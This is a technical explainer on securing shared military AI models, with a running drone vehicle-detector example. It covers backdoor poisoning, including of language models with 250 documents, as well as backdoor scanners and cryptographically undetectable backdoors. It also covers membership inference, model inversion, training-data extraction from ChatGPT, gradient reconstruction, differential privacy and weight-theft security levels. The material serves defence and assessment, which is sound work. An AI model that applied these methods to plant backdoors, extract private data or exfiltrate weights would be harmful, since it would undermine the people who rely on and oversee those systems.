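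Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training text included 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, although they trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an existing model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

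Souly and colleagues did not test image detectors, so their figure of 250 cannot be used to estimate how many images an attacker would need to poison A's detector. They also did not train models with more than 13 billion parameters. They tested only simple behaviours, such as writing gibberish or switching from English to German, and did not establish whether a backdoor introduced during initial training would survive realistic safety training.

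But the result is a good reason to distrust percentages. If 99.99% of the 5 million frames in Ukraine's Avengers dataset were clean, the other 500 could still be poisoned. Whoever checks a contributed model should ask how many images a single dishonest annotator could alter, and have a second company relabel a sample of each annotator's work.

### What backdoor scanners can find

The most extensive evidence on scanners comes from TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. Research teams submitted scanners, and the evaluators ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams converged on two methods, weight analysis and trigger inversion.

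Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and it works best when the model is small and the scanner can learn from a reference set of models known to be clean or backdoored. This suits the vehicle detector, since the partners could train a few hundred small detectors and plant backdoors in half of them. They should vary the training settings, because Reese and colleagues found that many scanners fitted their reference models too closely and were very sensitive to changes such as a different learning rate.

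Trigger inversion works backwards from the misbehaviour to the trigger. For the detector, the scanner looks for a pattern *p* and a mask *m*, which marks the pixels that the pattern covers, that make

average of L(x with p placed on m, "no vehicle") + λ × size of m

as small as possible. The average is over many images *x* that contain vehicles. *L* is the model's error if "no vehicle" were the right answer, and *λ* sets how strongly the search favours small patterns. If one small pattern hides vehicles in nearly every image, the scanner reports a possible backdoor. This takes much more computing than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

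One team tried to make the recovered triggers recognisable to people and came second in a competition that tested this. The organisers had planted 16 backdoors in an image classifier, and survey participants had to identify each recovered trigger from eight options. Participants recognised the team's reconstruction of a clownfish patch 92% of the time, but that of a strawberry patch only 17% of the time. When the trigger was a wood-grain texture over the whole image, only 5% chose correctly, fewer than would by guessing. An enemy's trigger might therefore be harder to recognise if it were a distinctive paint texture rather than a chevron.

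Some scanners do not need a large reference set. One successful method trains several "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then compares their weights with the original's. Discrepancies can reveal a backdoor. Such a scanner could help B, which receives only one model from A.

#### What an alarm means

Scanners also flag clean models. A clean model can learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which a scanner can mistake for planted backdoors. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural Trojans" and describe false positives as a persistent problem.

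Suppose a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and one contributed model in 100 has a backdoor. Out of 1,000 models, it will flag nine of the ten backdoored ones and about 50 of the 990 clean ones, so only about 15% of the flagged models will have a backdoor. These rates are illustrative, but they show why an alarm should lead to an investigation rather than an accusation against B. A natural shortcut is still worth fixing, because an enemy can exploit it too.

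If the investigation confirms a backdoor, A should discard the model. Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance. This detector is small enough for A to train a new one after removing the bad images.

Large language models are harder to check. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for the largest ones, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. In one of their experiments, a simple classifier that used a language model's internal values was very good at recognising when a backdoor was active. But they had trained it on examples of the trigger, which would not be available in an admission check.

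### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may not solve the whole problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable in principle. The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

Their more general result concerns an inspector who can only query the model. A dishonest developer can add a backdoor to any model by building in a check for a digital signature. The model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce. The inspector has practically no chance of finding such an input by trial and error. C could face this problem if A offered only query access.

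The other result holds even if the inspector has the weights, the architecture and the training data, but it covers a narrower class of models, those that learn from randomly generated features. The dishonest developer uses the prescribed data and training method and tampers only with the random numbers. A's detector is a deep network that learns its own features, so the proof does not cover it. A signature would also be hard to paint on a truck, because the camera would have to capture it almost exactly despite changes in light and distance.

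*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about backdoors planted only through training labels. If A's training program can learn the trigger rule from, say, 60 labelled examples, a defender can run the same program on 60 similar examples and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore cannot use labels to plant a rule that is easy for the model to learn but too hard for the defender to recover. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this prediction.

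However, the defender needs examples of inputs with and without the trigger, and C will usually have none until a vehicle with a chevron has already escaped detection. Kaneko treats finding those examples as a separate question. The proof also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers.

The two results make the training record more valuable. If A's own developers are honest and only an annotator is suspect, A faces the more limited threat that Kaneko describes. If an outside company trained the detector for A, that company could have used any of the other routes. A can reduce that risk by choosing the random seed itself and repeating the training to see whether it gets the same weights. Training can be hard to repeat exactly on some hardware, so A should require a repeatable setup in the contract.

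### What fine-tuning does to an inherited backdoor

Suppose A's release version has the chevron backdoor and B fine-tunes it on snow and forest images. None of B's images contains a yellow chevron, so the backdoor causes no errors for fine-tuning to correct. It may still weaken as the weights change for other reasons. If B keeps some of the weights fixed to save computing, the backdoor is more likely to survive.

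Souly and colleagues observed this weakening in a language model with 6.9 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, then trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor gradually became less reliable, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data. In one case it weakened faster at first than in another, but was stronger later. B therefore can't rely on a fixed amount of fine-tuning to make A's model safe.

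A weaker backdoor can also be harder to detect. In one TrojAI experiment, the four best scanners had separated clean from backdoored language models perfectly when the triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, their performance varied widely and at worst was little better than guessing. In an earlier test on question-answering models, however, most scanners did almost as well on weak backdoors as on strong ones.

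The repository's operator should therefore scan A's version before B fine-tunes it, when any backdoor that B would inherit is probably strongest, and scan B's version afterwards for anything new. If investigators later find a backdoor in A's version, the operator should suspend every model descended from it until that model's owner has tested it with the known trigger.

### Whether partners would accept one another's vetting

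In *A marketplace for mission-ready AI*, Long, Patel and Kandasamy (2025) propose a US defence marketplace where the Pentagon would vet each AI model once for many users. The Pentagon would let companies train models on government data in a secure environment and submit them to a central catalogue. It would check each model's relevance, performance, security, interoperability and ethics before listing it. Military units could then choose models from the catalogue, and the companies would earn money each time units used them.

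Vetting models before listing them is sensible because it can catch a bad one before several units depend on it. Units could also run competing models on the same problem, which would resemble the quarantine step. But the proposal describes only "basic validation" and common metrics, with no method for finding backdoors. A backdoored detector performs as well as a clean one until the trigger appears, so good scores and high usage could lead more units to adopt it. Kandasamy runs Latent AI, which sells AI for battlefield devices and could profit from such a marketplace.

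Long and colleagues propose that one Pentagon office set the standards while the armed services and commands run their own operations. They do not discuss allies, who would find this division of work harder because no single office has authority over all of them.

The main argument for accepting another country's vetting is that it saves work. Otherwise, 32 countries would each have to run the full check on every model, and small countries might skip it. But country B has an interest in seeing its own model approved, and its officers will not answer to country C's government if C's drones miss a tank. C also can't judge B's scan without knowing how often B's scanner fails.

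C could reasonably accept the repository's findings on origin and file format, which are easy to verify, and repeat the behavioural tests on its own terrain. The partners would gain more from running different scanners than from agreeing on one. Reese and colleagues found that combining scanners from several teams worked better than combining scanners from one team, although the benefit varied for new kinds of models.

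Suppose partners A, B and C each have a scanner that catches 70% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If the scanners fail independently, at least one will flag 97% of the backdoored models and 14% of the clean ones. Real scanners miss some of the same backdoored models, so the gain in detection would be smaller. The partners would also need to agree who investigates the extra false alarms.

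The countries could build trust in each other's scans with blind tests like those in TrojAI. A trains 40 detectors, plants backdoors in 20 of them and keeps the list secret. B and C send their scanners to A as sealed software packages, and a joint team runs them on all 40. B and C then each repeat the exercise with their own models. C can use B's test results to decide which of B's scans it needs to repeat.

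## Measuring what a model reveals about its training data

The admission check protects partners against a bad contribution. Contributors also worry about exposing their training data. Even if A's detector works perfectly, it may reveal something about the images A trained it on. Those images came from real flights, and A may never have shown them to anyone outside its own forces.

### What a contributor could give away

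A has several kinds of secret to protect:

- Sensor performance. A detector usually works best on vehicles about as large and as sharp as those it trained on. Someone with the weights can run it on one photograph at 20 levels of blur, see where it does best and estimate how much detail A's camera captures.
- Places and times of missions. A training image with a recognisable bridge and snow on the ground shows where A flew and roughly when.
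- Sources. If somebody took a photograph from a particular window, the picture points to the people who could reach that window.
- Enemy equipment that A has seen. If the detector has a label for a vehicle that the enemy has never shown in public, the enemy learns that A has photographed it.

The labels appear in the detector's output and usually in its model card, so learning them doesn't require an attack. Addad and colleagues use the term "property inference" for working out general characteristics of the training data, such as the sharpness of the images. Attacks that target the training examples take more work, and their success depends heavily on the type of model.

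### Membership inference

In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular image was in the training data. The attacker must already have the image. Suppose A filled gaps in its data with aerial photographs from a commercial supplier, and the enemy can buy the same photographs. If the enemy finds out which ones A used, it learns which bases A was interested in.

The attack works because training usually lowers a model's error more on the images it trained on than on similar images it has never seen. A strong version goes like this:

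1. The attacker collects aerial images like A's and trains 100 detectors of the same architecture on them. Fifty of the detectors also train on the photograph in question.
2. The attacker notes the error on that photograph for the 50 detectors that trained on it and for the 50 that did not.
3. The attacker runs A's detector on the photograph and calculates its error.
4. If that error looks much more like the errors of the first 50, the attacker flags the photograph as part of A's training data.

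An attacker can work through queries alone if the detector's outputs include confidence scores and the attacker knows roughly how A trained it. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested this kind of attack on models that sort small photographs into ten classes. The attack correctly identified 8.4% of the training images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others.

Results on large language models are much weaker. In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues tested several attacks on models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and most did little better than guessing. In 2025 Jamie Hayes and colleagues used a stronger method on models of up to 1 billion parameters, but in realistic conditions it still gave a random training document a higher score than a random outside document less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

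Large language models are typically trained on billions of documents, most of them only once or a few times. A's detector is trained repeatedly on the same few thousand images, so the weak results on language models should not reassure A.

#### What the enemy learns from a flag

Suppose that the supplier's catalogue has 10,000 photographs and A used 100 of them. Before any test, each photograph has a 1% chance of being in A's data. The enemy's test catches 5% of the true training images and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The chance that a flagged photograph really was in the training data is

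(0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.34, or about 34%

The test flags five of the 100 photographs A used and about ten of the other 9,900. The enemy misses 95 of A's photographs, but it now has a list of about 15, a third of which A used. If four photographs on the list show the same airfield, the enemy can reasonably conclude that A was interested in it.

The probability depends on what the enemy knew beforehand. If it had learned that A used half the catalogue, a photograph with the same flag would be 98% likely to have been in the training data.

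### Model inversion

An attacker who has no candidate images can try to recreate some by model inversion. With the weights, the attacker uses gradients much as in the search for an adversarial example:

1. Start with a grey or random image.
2. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's confidence that the image shows a tank.
3. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the confidence.
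4. Repeat until the model is almost certain that it sees a tank.

This simple method often produces a jumble of colours that the model classifies as a tank but a person would not recognise as one. Attackers therefore add a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model trained to produce realistic pictures, and search only among the pictures it can produce. The results look more convincing, but it is hard to tell how much of a picture came from A's images and how much from the GAN's training images.

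An attacker without the weights can also use a GAN, working only from the model's outputs. These black-box attacks can produce better images than comparable attacks that use the weights.

In 2015, Matt Fredrikson and colleagues inverted a face recognition model to recreate faces, and the best human judges matched the results to the right person in a line-up 95% of the time. Each class in that model was one person, so a typical image of the class was also a portrait. A's "tank" class covers many tanks in many places, so inverting it should give something like an average tank. But if A has a class for a prototype that it photographed once, inversion could give the enemy a rough picture of that vehicle.

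### The 2025 assessment pipeline

Inversion produces thousands of strange pictures, and analysts can disagree about what each one shows. Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, present a tool that scores the pictures automatically. They had found no existing tools that measure the risk from model inversion. They work at Concurrent Technologies Corporation, an American research organisation, and at the US Military Academy, which sponsored the work.

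The pipeline attacks an image classifier repeatedly and collects between 10 and 100 reconstructed images for each class. A vision-language model, which can describe pictures in words, then writes a caption for each image. The pipeline calculates four scores, all of them percentages of correct answers:

- Quality loss: how often an independent "evaluation model", trained on different images, puts a reconstruction in the right class.
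- Feature loss: how often the captions alone lead to the right class name.
- Label loss: how often a vision-language model picks the right name for a class from a list, using its reconstructions.
- Model stealing loss: how well an attacker's copy does on the target's training data. The attacker makes the copy by fine-tuning the evaluation model on the reconstructions.

The final figure, called the weighted composite accuracy loss, is

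0.25 × (quality + feature + label + model stealing)

Users can change the weights if one score matters more to them. A result below 55% counts as low risk, 55% to 65% as medium, and above 65% as high.

#### Results on everyday images

The team ran each configuration 30 times. Most of the experiments used STL-10, a public set of photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The team attacked three common architectures with a method that searches a GAN's pictures for those that most strongly activate a class. The test rated VGG16 as high risk, MobileNetV2 as medium and ResNet50 as low. Ten reconstructions per class gave about the same result as 100, so the test can use less computation.

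A second attack trained its own GAN, using the target model as a guide, and took between 12 and 48 hours. The longest run gave VGG16 a composite score of 60.72%. That run scored higher than the first attack on quality and model stealing, but its lower label loss lowered the average. VGG16 therefore went from high risk under the first attack to medium risk under the second.

The two captioning models that the team compared gave similar results on all three architectures. With one of them, InstructBLIP, the composite scores were 69.0% for VGG16, 64.27% for MobileNetV2 and 55.88% for ResNet50. This puts ResNet50 just inside the medium band, although the first experiment had rated it as low risk.

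#### Results on military vehicles

The fourth experiment is closest to the running example. Its target was a VGG16 model that sorted pictures into five classes: air defence, BMP armoured vehicles, BTR armoured vehicles, self-propelled artillery, and tanks. It classified about 70% of test images correctly. The team first attacked it with general-purpose tools, then with a GAN and vision-language models that they had fine-tuned on military vehicles.

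| Attacker's tools | Feature loss | Label loss | Quality loss | Model stealing loss | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 14.64% | 25.84% | 100.00% | 23.28% | 40.94% |
| Fine-tuned | 27.66% | 33.18% | 97.00% | 26.33% | 46.04% |

Both composite scores are in the low band, and most of each comes from quality loss. Shumaker and colleagues explain that the attack saves only images that the target classifies correctly, which raises the quality-loss score, and they accept that this score does not capture what the images show. The other three scores average 21% in the first row and 29% in the second, compared with 20% for guessing among five equally common classes.

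The copied model was also poor, and an attacker would have done better without the reconstructions. The evaluation model classified about 70% of test images correctly before it trained on them, but the resulting copy classified only 25% correctly, or 29% with the fine-tuned tools.

The fine-tuned tools are a worst case, because the team trained them on the target's own training data. A real attacker would have to use public pictures instead.

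#### How far the score can be trusted

Piorkowski and colleagues hold that a useful risk measure should be valid (it measures what the assessor cares about) and that a difference between two scores should indicate a real difference in risk. The pipeline does badly on validity. A wants to know whether a reconstruction resembles one of its photographs, but none of the four scores compares the two. Label loss rises when an attacker works out that a class is "tank", even though A lists that label in the model card.

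Differences between scores are also hard to interpret. Shumaker and colleagues attribute the low military scores partly to the target's low accuracy. If so, a better detector could get a worse score simply because it learned more about vehicles. The paper does not connect the limits of 55% and 65% to any particular harm. The experiments tested classifiers, which name the main object in a picture, rather than detectors like A's.

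The pipeline is still useful for comparisons. A could train its detector with two architectures, run the same attack on both and leave out the quality score. If accuracy is similar and one version leaks clearly more, A has a reason to choose the one that leaks less. If A replaced a secret vehicle's label with a number, the pipeline could also show whether an outsider can work out the name.

### Extraction of memorised text

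A language model can reproduce text from its training data word for word. An attacker can have the model continue the beginning of a document, or generate a large amount of text and look for passages to which the model assigns unusually high probability. Query access is enough for this, but an attacker with the weights can calculate how likely the model is to produce any given passage.

In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training data. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, a model with public weights, had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book. Most of the models they tested had not memorised most books.

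These results are consistent with the weak performance of membership inference. Attackers can rarely tell whether a document appeared once in a language model's training data, but they can sometimes recover text that appeared many times. A famous novel appears many times across the internet, and a radio frequency that staff copied into 300 reports would likewise appear many times in a military model's training data. Removing duplicates before training is therefore one of the easiest precautions.

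A contributor can measure the risk by planting invented secrets. Suppose it writes 100 sentences, each giving a made-up eight-digit grid reference for a made-up relay station, and puts some in the training text once and others ten or 100 times. After training, the contributor gives the model each sentence without the number. A guess would be right once in 100 million tries, so any correct answer shows memorisation. If the model completes the sentences that appeared ten times but none that appeared once, the contributor knows roughly how much repetition is dangerous.

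A's detector outputs only boxes and labels, so this attack does not apply to it.

### Reconstruction from federated updates

If the partners train a detector jointly, an attacker can also study the updates they send. To do this, the attacker must see one partner's update separately from the others. The aggregator can do so unless the partners mask their contributions.

The simplest case shows why an update can contain an image. Suppose that a model multiplies a pixel's brightness *x* by a weight *w* and adds a constant *b*, and that B trains on a single image. If *e* is the gradient of the error with respect to the model's output, the gradients for the weight and the constant are

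∂L/∂w = e × x and ∂L/∂b = e

If B sends 0.40 for the weight and 0.50 for the constant, the aggregator divides the first by the second and gets a pixel brightness of 0.80. It can do the same for every other pixel and recover the whole image exactly. With two images in the update, the division gives only a blend of them.

A deep network has no such shortcut for most of its layers. Instead, the attacker starts with a random image, calculates the update it would produce, and adjusts the image until that update matches B's. In 2020 Jonas Geiping and colleagues recovered recognisable single photographs this way, but they could recognise only a few images from an update based on 100. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues found in 2021 that the strongest attacks relied on extra information, such as the images' labels, and became much weaker without it.

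B would send the result of many training steps on 3,000 images, so an honest but curious aggregator would probably recover little. A dishonest one could recover more by altering the model it sends to B so that a single image dominates part of the update. The partners can make this harder by comparing the weights they receive in each round, because the aggregator should have sent everyone the same file. Comparing weights does not protect the finished model, which is still vulnerable to membership inference and inversion.

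### Cleaning the data first

Data sanitisation means removing sensitive details that the model does not need, so that A cannot leak them through the model. A would delete the coordinates, times and camera settings stored with each training image, crop out landmarks, and convert all images to the same moderate resolution so that they reveal less about A's best camera. It would also keep only one or two frames from each pass over a vehicle.

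Addad and colleagues recommend removing critical outliers as well, because nobody can yet measure privacy reliably enough to be sure that a model doesn't reveal them. An outlier is an image unlike the rest, such as the only photograph of a new missile launcher. Membership inference tends to work best on such images.

Cleaning the training data can make the detector less effective. Lower resolution makes small vehicles harder to find, and a detector that never trained on the launcher may miss it. But cleaning may also help A, since the people who check the images are likely to find wrong or contradictory labels.

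### Differential privacy

Cleaning depends on people spotting what is sensitive. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can affect the result, whether or not anyone thought it was sensitive. Let *M* be a training method that includes some randomness, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ by one image. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

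P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A small *ε* means the trained model would look almost the same with or without the image. The term *δ* allows for rare cases where this does not hold, and developers usually set it well below one divided by the number of images.

This puts a limit on the enemy's test. Let *S* be all the models for which the test would flag a certain photograph. With *ε* at 1 and *δ* near zero, the test can flag a true training image at most *e*, or 2.72, times as often as it flags other images. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it catches at most 0.27% of the true ones. The chance that a flagged photograph was in the data is then at most

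(0.01 × 0.0027) / (0.01 × 0.0027 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.027, or 2.7%

Before the test, a photograph has a 1% chance of having been in A's data. A flag from the test previously raised that chance to 34%, but now raises it to at most 2.7%. This limit holds for any attacker, even one with the weights and unlimited computing power.

The guarantee weakens quickly as *ε* grows. At *ε* = 8, the same calculation allows the flag to be right up to 91% of the time. The label "differentially private" on a model card therefore means little unless A also gives the value of *ε*.

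#### The cost in accuracy

At each training step, the usual method calculates a separate gradient for every image, shrinks any gradient that exceeds a set length, then sums the gradients and adds random noise. The length limit keeps any single image from moving the weights far, and the noise hides most of the movement that remains. The noise also hides some of what the model should learn, especially when the dataset is small, because there are fewer images to outweigh it.

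In 2022 Soham De and colleagues reached 81.4% accuracy with *ε* at 8 on the same small photographs where Madry's ordinary training had reached 95.2%. Starting from a model already trained on other images helped a great deal. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, this approach reached 86.7% with *ε* at 8, 4.3 percentage points below the best ordinary result at the time, and 83.8% with *ε* at 0.5. The guarantee did not cover the images used for the earlier training.

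This suggests that A should start from a model trained on public images and add the noise only while fine-tuning on its own images. These figures come from classifiers trained on much larger datasets, so A would have to measure the loss for its detector.

#### What the guarantee leaves out

The definition protects one image, but A usually wants to protect a mission. If five training images come from the same flight, the guarantee for the whole flight is five times weaker, with *ε* at 5 instead of 1. A flag for that flight could be right up to 60% of the time, given the same 1% starting chance and the same false alarm rate. A can define the protected unit as a flight before training, but must then add more noise.

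Differential privacy also does not hide facts that many images share. If A trained on 400 photographs of a new launcher from many flights, the detector should still recognise that launcher, and anyone who runs the detector can find that out. A has to remove the class to hide this.

### Whether approval of a model extends to its data

Addad and colleagues argue that the data strictly used to develop export-approved equipment may often be suitable for export too. They reason that a model embodies its training data and that the equipment is often worth more to its buyer than the raw data.

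The photograph from the window may have helped the detector a little to recognise trucks from the side. If B receives the detector, the attacks above might let B confirm that the photograph was in the data, but only if B already had a copy. B could see where the photographer stood if it received the photograph itself. The photograph is worth almost nothing to a buyer but could get a source killed, so its value to the buyer is a poor guide to the harm its release would do.

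The argument is much stronger for a cleaned picture of a common tank in an open field. The words "strictly" and "often" allow for exceptions. Addad and colleagues also want sensor details, places and times removed first, but they give no evidence of how often the data behind an approved model would pass a separate review.

Conversely, officials might approve a detector because of what it does, without checking which images it was trained on. This could easily happen if A makes its release version by fine-tuning its private one on cleaned images. The old images are no longer in the training set, but traces of them may remain in the weights. Addad and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on new data does not reliably remove such traces. They report, without giving a success rate, that a Thales team reconstructed confidential training data in 2023 during the CAID challenge, a contest run by the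 French defence procurement agency.

A should therefore train the release version from a public model and keep a list of every image used, with the name of the officer who cleared each one. If B may see every image on the list, B can probably have the model too. One exception is when the images together reveal something that no single image does, such as A's coverage of an entire enemy brigade. Approval to share the model should not count as approval to share the images.

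### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

The same question has come up on a much larger scale in the United States. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the companies' models had until then read classified documents only to answer questions and had not been trained on them.

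The training would take place in accredited data centres, where the department would combine a copy of a model with the data. The department would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The Pentagon planned to try unclassified material first, such as commercial satellite images. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the training would likely lead to more accurate and detailed answers about situations that resemble past events the public never heard about.

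The main objection is that users have different clearances. Intelligence agencies divide secrets into compartments, and an analyst may read only those needed for the job. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst interviewed in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), gives the example of an Iraq specialist who could ask a model for the real names of agents in Asia. Suppose a model trains on five compartments and each of 1,000 analysts has an independent 50% chance of being cleared for each one. Only about 31 analysts would be cleared for everything in the model. The problem grows in a coalition, where each member clears its own people and may keep secrets from the others.

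The alternative is retrieval-augmented generation. The secrets stay in separate libraries, and the system searches only those the user is cleared to read. It passes the relevant passages to a language model, which writes the answer. The system then deletes the session. Raymond's company, Unstructured, prepares documents for such systems, so he has a commercial interest in this solution. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, described the dilemma to German as a "Catch-22", because a model trained on enough information to be useful also contains too much sensitive information.

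Research on extraction suggests that the risk of a model revealing its training data is concentrated in repeated text, so the article goes too far when it suggests that the right prompt could reveal any file used in training. But an agency cannot easily prove that a model won't reveal a particular name, and differential privacy would not help much, because it is designed to hide the specific facts that analysts want.

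Retrieval also makes it easier to change suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a senior official's estimate in September that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of these workloads to other companies' models. If Anthropic's models had been trained on the secrets, the department would have had to repeat the training on the new models and destroy every copy of the old weights. With retrieval, it can connect a new model to the same libraries.

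Later announcements do not show that training on classified data has begun. The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026) reports agreements made in May to deploy models on classified networks, but deployment does not require training on the data there. For unclassified work, Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) reports OpenAI's assurance that it does not use data from the Pentagon's platform to train its public or commercial models, though this does not rule out using the data to train a separate military model.

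Retrieval cannot replace training for the vehicle detector. The detector has to recognise a tank within a fraction of a second on a drone with no data link, so the information it needs must be in its weights. A therefore has to control which data is used in training and test how much of it the trained model reveals.

### A leakage test for the vehicle detector

Suppose that 4,000 of A's 6,000 images remain after cleaning. A is willing to show them to B and C, but an enemy who captures a drone will also be able to study the detector. The testers therefore work with the weights and full knowledge of how A trained the model. They take five steps:

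1. Check the records. Every image must have an officer's clearance, and the release version must have started from a public model. A single uncleared image means that A has to retrain.
2. Train 20 test detectors in the same way as the release version, each on a random half of the 4,000 images. Attack each one by membership inference, using the other 19 for comparison. This gives 40,000 tests on images that a detector trained on and 40,000 on images it did not. Set the threshold so that the attack wrongly flags 40 of the second group, or 0.1%.
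3. Look for images that stand out. Each image was in the training data of about ten test detectors. If the attack flags it in five or more of them, A removes it and checks the other images from the same flight.
4. Run an inversion attack on the test detectors until it has produced 100 pictures. For each one, software finds the most similar image among those the detector trained on and the most similar among those it did not. Analysts then choose the closer match without knowing which is which.
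5. Give the release version to a small team and ask it for the camera's resolution, the places and months of the flights, and any vehicle type that A has not disclosed. A second team answers the same questions using only the model card.

For the running example, a reasonable standard is that a detector passes the membership test if the attack catches at most 1.1% of the training images, or 440 of the 40,000. A flag then raises the chance that a photograph was in the data from 1% to at most 10%, so an enemy who acted on the flags would be wrong at least nine times out of ten. A detector would fail if the attack caught 5% of the images, as it did in the earlier example, which would be 2,000 here. Training with *ε* at 2.4 and *δ* near zero would guarantee a pass.

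In the inversion test, the detector passes if the analysts choose the training image no more than 58 times out of 100. Analysts who only guessed would exceed 58 about 4% of the time. The detector fails the last step if the first team finds a protected fact that the second team could not find, and can show how the model revealed it.

The 10% limit is a judgement, and it assumes an enemy who starts out thinking each photograph has a 1% chance of being in the training data. An enemy who starts at 50% could become 92% sure from the same flag. If A expects such an enemy, it should set a stricter mark or leave out the commercial photographs.

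If the detector fails the test, A can remove the images that leaked, train for fewer rounds or add noise, and then test again for leakage and missed vehicles. B has to run the same test on its own version, because a pass for A's 4,000 images is no evidence about whether B's version leaks its 3,000 pictures of snow and forest.

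## Protecting model weights and responding when they leak

An enemy can still obtain a detector that passes all these tests. Model leakage, the loss of a model to an unauthorized party, happens in three ways: a thief or an insider copies the file from storage, an enemy captures a device that carries it, or someone with query access collects enough answers to train an imitation. The partners cannot recall a leaked file, so they need to agree in advance how they will respond.

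### RAND's five security levels

A, B and C guard closely related files in three countries, so they need a way to compare their security. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides a common scale. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights and sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources. Each security level (SL) on this scale describes the protection needed against one class and includes everything in the levels below it.

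| Level | Whom it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access control, multifactor authentication, a log of who opened the file |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, software that lets users work with the weights but makes copying hard, decoys |
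| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no outside connection, eight independent layers of defence |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024.

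Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework ties some of its recommended protections to RAND's levels, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt at a detailed standard for the top level. In a later report, RAND extended the five levels to the know-how behind AI models, which is harder to contain because it is spread across code, documents and people's memories.

There is much less evidence about how secure anyone is. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gave her own estimate of current security levels but said that nobody states them publicly. She also said that AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, which falls short of SL2.

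The scale needs to be adjusted somewhat for a military repository. RAND wrote it for single organisations with very large models that customers use online, whereas the detector is small, works offline and has several holders. The partners' overall security level is that of the weakest holder. If B's server meets SL4 but C's office meets only SL1, a professional hacker can probably get the file from C with moderate effort.

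B's server faces a hostile intelligence service, which suggests it needs SL4. But it would make little sense for B to pay for SL4 on the version that C's drones carry over enemy ground every day. For that version, B should spend mainly on detecting theft, so that C can change its tactics. A's private version never leaves home, so it should be protected at SL4.

### How file size affects theft

An intruder in B's network has to send the stolen file out, and a limit on outgoing traffic slows this down. The time needed is the size of the file divided by the permitted rate:

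| | Vehicle detector | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50 million | 1 trillion |
| Bytes per parameter | 2 | 1 |
| File size | 100 megabytes | 1 terabyte |
| Time to send at 1 megabyte a second | 100 seconds | 11.6 days |
| Limit that makes the theft last 11.6 days | 100 bytes a second | 1 megabyte a second |

Security staff have a fair chance of noticing a transfer that runs for 11 days, but almost none of stopping one that takes less than two minutes. B cannot solve this with a stricter limit, because at 100 bytes a second the server could hardly return the boxes for one busy image. The thief could also compress the detector to one byte per parameter and halve the transfer time.

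The detector is also easier to hide in ordinary traffic. If B's server sends out 2 gigabytes a day, the detector would add 5% to one day's traffic, while the language model would equal 500 days of traffic.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights, a measure it said was useful because the weights are so large. RAND found that experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them very effective and only a minor inconvenience, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. The limits are clearly ineffective for a model as small as a 100-megabyte detector. They also do not stop an insider from copying even a large model onto a portable drive, which can hold a terabyte.

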